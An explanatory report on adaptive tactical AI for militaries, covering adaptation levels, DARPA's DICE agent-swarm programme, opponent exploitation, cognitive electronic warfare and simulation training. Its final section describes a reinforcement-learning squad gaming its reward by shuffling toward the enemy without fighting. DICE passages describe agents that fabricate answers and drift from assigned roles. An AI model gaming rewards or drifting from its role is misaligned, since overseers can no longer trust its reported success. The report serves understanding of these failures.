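# Adaptive, low-power tactical AI: how it works, how it is tested and how it can fail

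## What adaptive tactical models are and why armed forces want them

Adaptive tactical models are AI models that run on equipment at the tactical edge, where troops and vehicles operate far from data centres and often without a reliable network. They change their behaviour when an opponent or the surroundings change. Such a model might choose a radio channel, recognise objects in sensor data or help a commander plan.

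Armed forces want adaptive tactical models because ordinary models have two weaknesses. First, a fixed model becomes less useful when the opponent changes its signals, camouflage or tactics. New netting on a vehicle or a new radio waveform can make a good detector perform poorly, often with no sign of the failure in its output. Second, the largest commercial models run in distant data centres, so a unit that loses its link also loses the model. In the Pacific, the link is long even in peacetime. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* reports that the US regional command's second-largest data centre is 9,000 miles from its headquarters in Hawaii. Data centres are also targets. Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) cites Iran's targeting of an Amazon facility in Bahrain.

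### Basic terms

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image or a set of signal strengths, into an output, such as a label or a choice. Its weights are the stored numbers that determine the output for each input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a good score. Inference applies the trained model to new input without changing the weights. When the output is an action, engineers call the rule that maps observations to actions a policy.

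Reinforcement learning is one way to train a policy. The model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. The training program then adjusts the weights to favour actions that led to higher rewards. Smack Technologies, an American start-up that builds planning software for the armed forces, uses this method. Its chief executive, the former Marine Andy Markoff, described the procedure in Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*. The company interviews military experts, encodes their knowledge together with the physics of sensors and aircraft, and generates a scenario. The experts go through it frame by frame and mark what would never happen. The company then produces thousands of variations of the corrected scenario for the model to train on.

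Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. If the training examples come from a distribution P and the inputs in the field come from a different distribution Q, an error rate measured on P is a poor guide to the error rate on Q. In civilian products the shift is mostly unintended, resulting from a change of season or a new camera, but in war the enemy causes it deliberately and has good reason to push Q towards the inputs the model handles worst.

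Military models also start with a gap in their training data. According to Washington Technology, Markoff told reporters, "There is no training set for World War Three." A simulator can fill that gap only with someone's expectations of how the enemy will fight, and those expectations become outdated. Markoff told Cerebral Valley that his own knowledge had been losing relevance since he left the Marines in 2017, and that the company needs to keep bringing in people with recent experience.

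### Four levels of adaptation

Suppliers use "adaptive" for systems that have little in common. It helps to ask what changes inside the system, and when. In the table, *o* is what the system observes, *a* is the action it takes, *w* is the weights, *m* is a memory and π is the policy.

| Level | What changes | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model that reacts | Only the input | *a* = π(*o*; *w*), with *w* fixed |
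| Frozen model with a memory | A stored record or estimate of the opponent | *a* = π(*o*, *m*; *w*), with *w* fixed and *m* updated by a fixed rule |
| Retraining between missions | The weights, after data collection and testing | *w* gives way to a new *w*′, which stays fixed during the mission |
| Online learning | The weights, during use | *w* changes after each result or batch of results |

Suppose a radio can use four channels and has to avoid interference. Its developers trained it against interference that stayed on one channel, and it learned to move up one channel whenever its current channel was noisy, going from channel four back to channel one. This works every time against interference that stays on one channel.

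Now the opponent starts to sweep its interference upwards, one channel a second. The radio on channel one meets noise and moves to channel two, just as the interference gets there. The radio moves to channel three and meets the interference again. A frozen model that only reacts can lose every second of the transmission, even though it responds to each input as its designers intended.

Another version of the same radio keeps a record of the last ten seconds and has been trained in advance to use it. Its weights are still frozen, but after a few seconds the record shows interference moving up one channel at a time. The radio then jumps to the channel that the interference has just left, has three clear seconds there, and jumps again before the sweep returns. It now holds an opponent model, a running estimate of what its opponent is doing or will do. If the operator switches the radio off and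 wipes its memory, the estimate is erased and the radio returns to the state that the testers approved.

The memory helps only with the kinds of patterns that the developers foresaw. If the opponent stops sweeping and instead listens for the radio and transmits on whichever channel it hears, a record of past channel numbers is nearly useless. With retraining between missions, the unit brings its recordings back, and engineers train a new version that sends shorter bursts at irregular times. They then repeat the old tests and load the new weights into every radio. The new version may work well, but the opponent can use its new tactic during the days this takes.

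With online learning, the radio would do this work itself. After each burst, it would check whether the receiver had acknowledged the message and adjust its weights slightly to favour whatever had worked. It might find the short-burst solution within minutes, but by evening it might also be running a policy that no engineer has examined and that was shaped partly by signals the opponent chose to send.

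Memory and online learning are less distinct mathematically than they appear in the table, since both use incoming data to change a set of numbers. In practice, a frozen model with a memory has a fixed rule for updating and using its running estimate, so testers can try that rule beforehand against many kinds of opponent, whereas online learning changes the rule itself. Online learning also requires the device to train the model as well as run it, which uses energy that a battery may not have.

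There is more public evidence for some of the four levels than for others. Frozen models that react to their surroundings are plausibly already in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can pick out targets by itself where radio control fails. It also describes the quadcopters of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, which could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. Fixed weights would be enough for everything in these accounts, though neither establishes how the software works internally. The public material on frozen models that keep an estimate of a particular opponent is mainly company descriptions and research plans.

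Updating between missions has better support. In *Software-Defined Defence* (2026), Sofia, Mendez and colleagues at the Munich research institute fortiss argue that experience in Ukraine shows the effect of fast software changes, on a timescale of months, including changes to how autonomous systems behave. That claim covers software changes in general, not only new model weights. They call the underlying problem the lifecycle paradox: states buy military hardware over decades, while the AI models inside it may need updates within days or hours. Fortiss offers itself as a technical partner for closing that gap, so it has a stake in the diagnosis.

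There is no clear public case of online learning in a fielded system. The closest is a statement of intent by Joshua Hobgood of Amazon's cloud business, who told an audience that his team "wanted to create a system that could continuously learn" for special operations forces in the Pacific. Defense One reports that the design assumed a working connection up to the start of a conflict, with most of the inference done in the cloud. That is quite different from a device that retrains itself in the field. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no such systems exist, because armed forces seldom publish how their radios and sensors work.

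### Who asks for such systems

Bala Selvam, who became chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific in early 2025, told Amazon's representatives, "I want to solve for AI at the edge," according to Hobgood's account in Defense One. They drew up a plan to replace computing centres meant for divisions of 20,000 or more with smaller ones for battalions of a few thousand. The smaller centres need less power, and the planners hope they are harder to target. As the work went on, both men came to think that smaller models could deliver useful results with far less computing.

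When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for robotic and autonomous systems on 30 September 2026, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth was arguing for faster procurement and fielding, and did not say in that statement that a model should change its own weights.

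Sellers and investors speak more directly about opponents and lost links. Smack Technologies' *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B to Bring Intelligent Autonomy* (2026) judges military AI by whether a dispersed force can still act coherently while communications degrade, supplies run out and "the adversary adapts in real time". Sherman Williams, whose fund AIN Ventures invests in defence start-ups, told Washington Technology that a model 85% as capable as a leading one, but able to run on a broken network, beats a better model in an unreachable data centre. He also reports strong interest from special operations forces and the Pacific command. Both sources have a commercial stake, and the 85% is a figure of speech, but the trade-off they describe between general ability and availability is real.

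Engineering explains only part of the demand. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Stone reported for Reuters in August that the rupture sent the services looking for other suppliers, including Smack. OpenAI presented keeping its models off the battlefield as a safeguard. Its national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, wrote in a post quoted by Washington Technology that a contract limited to cloud access keeps the models out of weapons and sensors. A small model that works without a network removes that barrier, though its makers may add other safeguards.

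### DARPA's DICE programme

The most detailed public statement of what the Pentagon's researchers want is *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a call for proposals dated 10 June from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. DICE concerns large groups of AI agents, which are programs built around general-purpose models that plan, use tools and exchange messages. The aim is a group that carries out long missions without a central planner and without a human directing every action, but stays under human control and keeps to the user's intent.

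DARPA criticises current multi-agent systems for relying on one orchestrator, either a scripted workflow or another AI agent, to assign tasks and collect results. If the orchestrator fails, the whole group fails. As missions grow, they exceed the amount of context its model can handle, and it must receive information about any change before it can send back a revised plan. DARPA also says that language models tend to invent answers when information is missing instead of waiting or asking, that one compromised agent can spread errors through the group, and that agents drift from their assigned roles over many exchanges. DARPA's programme is partly based on the premise that larger models will not fix these problems, which its first phase tests by comparing decentralised groups with a centrally controlled one. DARPA expects central control to remain better for some tasks with well-defined workflows.

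The proposed remedy is a small piece of software, an adaptor, attached to each agent. The adaptor's first job is to coordinate the agents, for which DARPA sketches an auction. An agent that receives a mission may pass it on, offer to do the part that suits its skills and broadcast the rest, or volunteer for all of it. If an agent drops out, the group auctions that agent's task again without changing the rest of the plan. The adaptor's second job is to control the agent during inference. If it has access to a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer, researchers can compare them with and without an assigned role and use the difference to push the agent back towards that role. With closed models, the adaptor would use memory, context and incentives instead. Because these methods steer a model "without full retraining", DICE belongs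 mostly with frozen models that keep a memory, although DARPA also invites proposals based on reinforcement learning.

The programme is to last 36 months, and its targets rise steeply:

| | Phase 1 (9 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages in a mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Growth of messages needed to replan, for *n* agents | *n*² | *n* log *n* | *n* |
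| Steps an agent must keep its role | No fixed number, no attack | 1,000, under attack | 10,000, under attack |

The requirement in the replanning row is the hardest to meet. Ignoring constant factors, *n*² growth means 250,000 messages for 500 agents, which a network might handle, but ten billion for 100,000 agents. Linear growth reduces that to 100,000, so each agent can send only a few messages when something goes wrong, and no agent can receive messages from all the others.

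To measure how well an agent keeps to its role, DARPA suggests calculating its incoherence, which is the variance of its errors divided by its total error (squared bias plus variance). An agent that makes the same mistake every time scores near zero, and one whose mistakes are random scores near one. A consistently wrong agent can therefore score well, so DARPA also scores mission success.

All of this happens in simulation. DARPA does not require high-fidelity physics, and the evaluators will simulate failure or capture by instructing an agent to behave as if it had failed or been captured. The primary metrics are the numbers of agents, messages and steps, and none measures power use. DARPA told bidders to budget from February 2027, so there are no results yet. Success would show that the coordination method works among simulated agents, but not that it could run on a soldier's battery.

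### Smack Technologies: Omega and Alpha

Smack Technologies' products are much closer to reaching a customer, and much less is publicly known about them. Two Marine special operations veterans founded the company in 2024, and it announced $32 million of investment in March 2026 and another $61 million in August. Of its two product lines, Omega is planning software for command staffs, and Alpha is meant to bring similar models to a flexible forearm display, replacing the whiteboard that some troops now strap there.

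Omega reads intelligence and planning documents and proposes courses of action, which staff then adjust. If a sensor, weapon or supply becomes unavailable, it proposes a repaired plan. Markoff says Omega consists of many small specialised models, combining classical planning algorithms with reinforcement learning, and that each site can keep working when communications fail. The company claims that Omega produces options in minutes and repairs plans in seconds. Military Times' *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (2026) describes the software from a 14-minute demonstration video that the company supplied. No independent test of these claims is public.

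Smack's contracts are at an early stage. The company won prototyping work from the Joint Fires Network and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, which it valued at "more than seven figures" combined, according to Stone. Vincent (2026) reports in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* that Smack added a prototype agreement with US Special Operations Command in October 2026, worth up to $7.5 million. Markoff expects production use in several services within months. A prototype contract shows that a customer is interested enough to pay for a trial, but it is little evidence of how the software performs against an opponent who is trying to fool it.

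Markoff's statements about the four levels are unusually clear. "We prioritize offline learning," he told Vincent, because adversaries will flood the battlefield with false data. He said the company therefore checks new data before any model learns from it, retrains only the model that needs it, and sends out a vetted update. This describes retraining between missions, although the company's publicity dwells on adversaries who adapt in real time. The two are consistent if the system handles fast changes by replanning with frozen weights and slow ones by retraining. Still, his statements suggest that online learning is not this supplier's first priority.

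In Military Times' *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (September 2026), Markoff said that development of Alpha had begun about four months earlier, that he expected a working prototype within a year, and that contracts might follow within two years. Stone had reported a target of 10 to 20 prototype units in six months, which is a faster schedule unless those early units would not count as "working". Markoff calls Alpha the harder problem because the model has to run on field hardware with little or no connectivity. The notes to his interview on the podcast The Startup Defense also list power supply among the problems that builders have to solve early.

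### Adaptation and weapon autonomy

An adaptive system changes its behaviour but does not necessarily decide whom to attack, though public argument often confuses "adaptive" with "autonomous". The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons, in Directive 3000.09 of 2023, concern only the selection and engagement of targets. The Pentagon is now reviewing that directive.

- **An autonomous weapon system**, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", in the wording that DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes.
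- **An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is a variety of the same thing. An operator can override it, but it needs no further input to select and engage.
- **A semi-autonomous weapon system** may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes unarmed, unmanned platforms, according to the extract in GlobalSpec's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It also sets requirements for testing. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the directive does not require a human in the loop for every engagement, although officials often claim it does. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has no agreed meaning, according to Just Security.

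These definitions don't refer to weights, memory or training, so a weapon can be autonomous and entirely fixed. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, long before anyone discussed retraining a model at the front. The four-channel radio could use online learning continuously and still not be a weapon. Omega can revise a plan every few seconds without firing anything, as long as people choose among its proposals and give the orders. Policy may also determine how autonomous the same hardware is. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can perform a whole mission by itself, while Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

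The two properties can nevertheless affect each other. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still engaging a group that the operator selected. The more freely a weapon adapts its search, the less the operator's original choice determines what it attacks. Retraining raises a similar problem. If new weights lead a recognition model to classify a wider range of vehicles as "tank", the same instruction from the operator covers more objects, even though the weapon's official category has not changed.

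## How a model adjusts to an opponent

A model adjusts to an opponent by repeatedly observing the opponent's actions, estimating what the opponent will do next, choosing a response and using the result to revise the estimate. The four-channel radio with a memory does this every few seconds. After it recognises the sweep and jumps to a clear channel, it checks whether the receiver acknowledged the message. An acknowledgement supports the estimate, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, because a hill or a flat battery at the other end would have the same effect.

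### What the model tries to maximise

To choose a response, the model needs a measure of success. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, which describes a prototype planning tool for the US Army, gives the usual one for reinforcement learning. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here *r*₀ is the reward at the present step, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. E is the expected value, the average over everything the model cannot control.

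An action's expected return is an average over possible outcomes, which depend partly on the opponent's choices. If the opponent changes its policy, the same action has a different expected return, even if the terrain, equipment and model's weights stay the same.

### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is the policy that gets the best average result against a particular opponent policy. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, called the value of the game.

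In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which averages 0 whatever the opponent does. If the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Rock would average 0 and scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response.

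If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the paper player loses 1 in each round it keeps playing paper, which cancels the gain from four earlier rounds. A learner that takes ten rounds to detect the switch therefore loses what it earned in the previous forty.

There are compromises between the two policies:

| Policy | Average result against the rock-heavy opponent | Average result against the worst possible opponent |
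|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Rock a third of the time, paper two-thirds | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The policy in the middle row keeps two-thirds of the gain with a third of the risk. It never plays scissors, the move that does worst against a rock-heavy opponent, but still plays rock some of the time to protect against an opponent who switches to scissors. The loss in the last column is the policy's exploitability, the most that an ideal opponent could win beyond the value of the game.

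The learner also has to detect that the opponent favours rock. This opponent will play rock about ten times in 20 rounds, but an opponent who picks moves at random will play it ten or more times in about one match out of eleven. If the learner acts after 20 rounds, it will sometimes take on the risk of playing paper against a random opponent, where it has nothing to gain. It also gains nothing while it waits for more evidence.

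### Exploiting an opponent safely

Safe exploitation aims to profit from an opponent's mistakes while limiting the worst-case loss. Early researchers conjectured that no one could exploit an opponent without risking a result below the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm then found conditions under which this is possible. The conditions depend on gifts, which are opponent strategies that lose value even against a player who sticks to the equilibrium. A player can risk the winnings from gifts on exploitation without falling below the value of the game. Rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts because the equilibrium policy earns 0 against every strategy, so exploiting the rock-heavy opponent always involves some risk.

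A less strict approach accepts a fixed amount of risk. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) starts from a policy with a known worst-case expected result and limits how far below that result any other policy's worst case may fall. The limit also covers probes, which are moves a player makes mainly to learn how the opponent reacts. An error in the opponent model can reduce the profit, but the worst-case expected result stays within the limit.

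The restricted response is one way to find policies within such a budget. The player solves the game as if the opponent will follow the estimated policy with probability *p* and play freely otherwise. In the rock-paper-scissors example, *p* = 0.8 gives the middle row of the table. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that, for some values of *p*, this method greatly reduces the player's exposure while reducing its profit only slightly.

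*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) turned this into a procedure that runs during play. The program starts with the equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions. It treats a habit as real only when a statistical interval around the observed frequency lies clearly above or below the equilibrium frequency. It then computes a restricted response and, before using it, calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it. If that amount exceeds the budget, the program discards the response and tries a more cautious one. Because this calculation uses the rules of the game and not the opponent model, an error in the opponent model cannot push the possible loss over the budget.

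They tested the program mainly on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Against 24 scripted opponents, once play had settled, it earned 6.2 times as much as a method that waits for firm proof before exploiting. That cautious method never tried to exploit any of the 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions. Another method, which mixed the equilibrium with a full best response, exceeded the risk budget 13.6 times over. Rock-paper-scissors shows the same weakness. Following the equilibrium with probability one-third and playing paper otherwise earns the same 0.17 as the middle row but risks 0.67 instead of 0.33.

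The guarantee holds only if the rules and payoffs are known and the game is small enough for a computer to check every possible reply. A battlefield rarely meets these conditions. The guarantee also covers only average results, so a player can still lose badly in a single hand. A radio operator can use the idea of a risk budget but can't rely on the proof.

### Four ways to adjust

Bayesian inference is the easiest method to follow. The developers list the types of opponent they expect, and the model updates the probability of each type as evidence arrives. Suppose the list contains only the rock-heavy player and a random player, at even odds. Each rock multiplies the odds in favour of the rock-heavy type by 0.50/0.33 = 1.5, and each other move multiplies them by 0.25/0.33 = 0.75. After 10 rocks in 20 rounds, the odds are 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%.

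This works quickly when the list is short and correct. But if the real opponent plays only scissors, after ten rounds the model assigns a 95% probability to the random player, because that is the closer of its two types. It then scores an average of 0, although rock would win every round.

A frozen network with a memory can adjust to an opponent without an explicit list. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a network for Leduc hold'em that keeps running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. The network learned how to respond to different counts. It can adjust within a game and respond to combinations of habits that no one listed in advance, but it learned from a limited range of opponents.

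Replanning chooses a response at the moment of decision by simulating what may happen next. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) uses it for repeated negotiation. A language model reads the record of earlier rounds and plays the part of the opponent, so the planner can try out offers before making one. The method avoids repeated fine-tuning, which needs too much data and computing for quick adjustment. However, the simulation reflects the opponent's average past behaviour, as if that behaviour were fixed. The paper argues that the planner can still adapt to an opponent who changes.

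Replanning can also fail even when each new plan is an equilibrium. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes a program that recomputes an equilibrium before each move and plays an action from it. An opponent may be able to exploit the program heavily, because actions from different equilibria do not necessarily form one sound policy.

Updating a model's weights can produce responses the developers did not prepare. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) studies a radar that learns which frequencies to use while someone interferes with it. According to the paper, a weakness of earlier methods is that they assume the radar already knows what kind of interference it faces. The paper's method updates the strategy from results without that knowledge. Of the four methods, updating the weights usually needs the most data and energy,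 and training on new data can damage old skills.

A drone could combine the methods by using memory to react within seconds, replanning its route within minutes and receiving new weights after the mission.

### Self-play and populations of opponents

All four methods depend on the opponents that the developers planned for or used in training. In self-play, the model trains against copies of itself. Its opponent improves as it does, so the developers don't have to script an opponent for every skill level.

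Self-play can repeat the same cycle of strategies, though. If a copy favours rock, the model learns to play paper. The next copy plays paper, so the model learns scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but none is better overall. The model may also never face a tactic that its copies have no reason to use.

Training against a population of opponents reduces both problems. The developers keep old versions of the model, add scripted opponents with different habits and may train others to beat the current version. The model then has to do well against the whole group. One method surveyed in *SOM* (2026) keeps generating new opponents during training for this purpose. However, even a thousand opponents with different levels of aggression may all share an assumption that a real enemy does not.

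### Experiments with opponents not seen in training

Caen and colleagues trained their poker network against 50 opponents, which they made by distorting the equilibrium policy in various directions. They then tested it against 12 others kept out of training. Each test consisted of three runs of 3,000 hands, and an equilibrium player received the same cards for comparison.

On average, the network earned 0.106 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium player (a big blind is the basic betting unit). It did better against eight of the 12 opponents. Its largest gain, 0.821 against a player who raised wildly, makes up almost two-thirds of the total gain. Without that opponent, the average gain falls to about 0.04. Against a player who called slightly too often, the network did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium player. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against someone who seldom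 folded. Against the equilibrium itself, the network lost 0.050 a hand more than the equilibrium player did.

The network therefore profited from large mistakes but often lost money when it adjusted its play to exploit small ones. The test opponents were new, but they came from the same procedure as the training opponents. Their policies were also fixed, so none of them adapted to exploit the network's adjustments.

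Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested a different situation, in which the players see little of each other. Two players collect food on an 11-by-11 grid and see only two or five cells in each direction. An opponent model uses the learner's last 50 observations to map where the other player is probably heading. The researchers trained it on finished games, labelling each moment with the food that the opponent eventually reached.

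The learner trained against an opponent that went for the nearest food. The researchers then froze it and compared it with a similar learner without the map. On the harder of two grids, which had seven pieces of food, the results with the more reliable training method were:

| Opponent | Extra food per game, seeing two cells | Extra food per game, seeing five cells |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the nearest food (used in training) | 0.64 ± 0.20 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
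| Picks food at random (new to the learner) | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Races the learner to its nearest food | 0.12 ± 0.39 | 0.02 ± 0.09 |

The ± figures show the spread over only three training runs, so the small differences mean little. The second opponent was only partly new, because the opponent model had seen its behaviour in earlier training but the learner had not.

The last row is the most relevant to war. An opponent looking for food reveals its goal through its movements. The third opponent's goal is to block the learner, so predicting where it is going adds little to what the learner already knows about its own plans. An enemy unit hunting a radio may be similar. The radio's operator would gain little from inferring the unit's destination, though estimating when and from where it will arrive could still help.

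Relying on an opponent model also has a drawback. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the map during the game, the learner went from leading its rival by 0.64 to trailing it by 0.47. Some of that drop may have occurred because the learner had never seen a blank map in training. A broken sensor could have the same effect in the field.

### Adaptive electronic warfare

Electronic warfare is the contest to detect, disrupt and protect radio and radar signals. Of all military fields, it has the longest public record of attempts to automate the whole loop.

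Traditionally, specialists study an enemy radar, design a response to it and load a description of the radar and the response into a library on the aircraft. The aircraft's equipment then matches incoming signals against that library. In a talk reported in Defense Daily's *DARPA Developing Aircraft Brains That Can Think, Learn Mid-Mission*, Arati Prabhakar, then director of DARPA, said that aircraft were meeting signals no one had recorded before, and that an effective response could take weeks or months to develop. Older radars changed slowly because their behaviour depended on their hardware, whereas digital radars can change with their software.

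DARPA started two programmes to shorten that delay. BLADE dealt with radio communications, and DARPA invited proposals for it in July 2010 (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010)). ARC, which dealt with radar, followed two years later (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012)). DARPA describes four tasks for ARC: separate an unknown radar signal from all the others, work out what threat it poses, create and transmit a response, and judge the effect from the radar's visible behaviour.

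The fourth task is the hardest to do reliably. The friendly radio in the earlier example gets an acknowledgement when a message arrives, but an enemy radar doesn't report whether a countermeasure worked. The system has to infer its reward from a change in the enemy's signal, but that change may have another cause or be deliberate deception.

The contractors reported progress, though these are their own descriptions of their work. In June 2016, Lockheed Martin announced flight tests of BLADE on a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engined aircraft. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) reports that the system detected, analysed and jammed adaptive radio links. I-Connect007's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* gives the response time as "minutes, not months". BAE Systems claimed that its ARC system had countered advanced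 threats in a closed-loop test environment (Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*).

Paul Tilghman, who managed both programmes, predicted that the technology would be available in five to ten years. He said in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that electronic warfare suited autonomous AI because the AI did not control a lethal system and could correct a bad decision almost immediately. This reasoning holds when a response merely fails, but one that blocks a friendly radio at a critical moment may do harm before anyone corrects it.

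DARPA's *BLADE* page now lists the programme as complete, but the Air Force did not regard the problem as solved. In Breaking Defense (2023), a wing commander named Koslov called cognitive electronic warfare, the usual name for such systems, more a "buzzword" than a reality for the near term. He said equipment that reprogrammed itself at the front was "pretty far away". In a later Breaking Defense article, he accepted that the technology was real but said such equipment was still a few years off. One aircraft may also not receive an unfamiliar signal often enough to analyse it, according to the later article. Koslov's preferred solution was to send recordings to specialists at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

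The Air Force has sped up the human part of the loop. According to Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*, the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing can now update more than 30 systems about new threats within three hours, whereas it used to issue updates quarterly.

Programmers quickly updated the Angry Kitten, a jamming pod that aircraft carry, between missions in a test described in AFRL's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test*. They prepared data files before the flights, and team members on the ground wrote updates for the next day. The Aviationist's *USAF Testing Angry Kitten EW Pod on C-130 as F-16 Integration Progresses* (2025) credits the pod with a cognitive capability based on machine learning, but the word "cognitive" can hide how much of this work people do. In 2026, the Air Force tested sending threat updates to the pod by satellite (The War Zone's *Angry Kitten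 jamming pod testing on HC-130J focuses on receiving threat updates*). A photograph from March 2026 shows an F-16 carrying the pod during Operation Epic Fury, possibly its first use in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130*.

Raytheon's CADS, an AI add-on for equipment that warns pilots of radar, seems to have moved furthest towards analysis on the aircraft. Breaking Defense (2025) reported its unveiling and a flight test on an F-16. The War Zone's *AI-Enabled Cognitive Electronic Warfare Capability Plugs Into F-16’s Existing Radar Warning Receiver* (2025) describes it as an early form of technology that can adapt to signals missing from the threat library. Raytheon's partner Deepwave (2026) announced the delivery of the first production units in March 2026 and said that the Air National Guard had deployed CADS on its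 F-16s. Deepwave describes CADS as identifying and ranking threats, which a frozen model could do.

In July 2026, L3Harris and Shield AI announced a test flight in which software redirected drones around hostile signals without human help (Soha's *L3Harris và Shield AI trình diễn hệ thống AI tự điều khiển*). The announcement describes replanning, in which one system supplied data about the threats and another changed the routes. Research on protecting friendly signals takes a similar approach. The U.S. Army's *Army fast-tracks adaptable radars for congested environments* describes radar software that learns how interference changes and then switches to a clear part of the spectrum, and DARPA (2022) announced a programme for processors that would let radios recognise new signals as they arrive.

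Public sources document faster updates by people, onboard recognition and automatic replanning, but not a fielded system that invents a new countermeasure and learns from the result by itself.

### COMBAT: an adaptive enemy for exercises

Commanders, like electronic warfare systems, need realistic opponents to practise against. In US Army exercises, people usually play the enemy and follow established tactics. DARPA's COMBAT programme aimed to create AI models of enemy brigades that challenge friendly forces in simulations and adapt to their actions. DOT&E's *COMBAT* (2023), a summary from the Pentagon's operational test office, lists further goals: produce several feasible enemy plans quickly, explain the recommended ones, and react in ways that human role-players cannot easily match.

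The summary describes intentions but gives no results. If the method works, it could supply the varied opponents that training needs, and it might reveal a weakness in a plan before a real enemy finds it. But the method's enemy would still learn in a simulator, so it might develop tactics that work only because the simulator is inaccurate.

### Simulation and the field

Corbett's prototype simulator places two squads of about ten soldiers each in a digital copy of a training village in California. The soldiers move in fixed formations and cannot take cover inside buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery. The prototype does not include weather, vehicles or aircraft. Corbett argues that, despite these limits, the simulation can help a leader estimate marching times and likely engagement distances.

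Such gaps affect a learned policy more than a human planner. A sergeant knows that the enemy may be inside a house, but a policy doesn't learn to check houses if nobody could enter them in training. Adding detail to the simulation helps but slows training. There is little independent evidence. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy limits public evaluations of complete military planning systems.

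### When the reward leaves something out

Corbett also found that a high reward did not mean a successful mission. The simulated squad had orders to destroy an enemy squad. It received 5 points for doing so, 0.45 for each enemy killed and 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy. It lost points for casualties, for collisions and for moving away.

After 3.8 hours of training on a desktop computer, the average reward had levelled off at 7.75, yet the squad had killed no one and lost no one. Corbett then trained four variants. The one with the highest average reward, 8.66, also killed no one. The only variant that killed any enemies averaged one kill and half a friendly loss per episode, and its average reward was just 2.04.

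Corbett thinks the program probably settled on a locally optimal policy, one that small changes could not improve although a much better one existed. The list of rewards suggests a more specific cause, the points given for approaching the enemy. Only kills and approaching earn points, so a squad that scores 7.75 without a kill must get nearly all of them from approaching. Stepping forwards and then back even produces a small net gain, because the penalty for retreating is only 0.0008. The designers added the approach reward to guide the program towards the real goal, but the program could collect it without reaching that goal.

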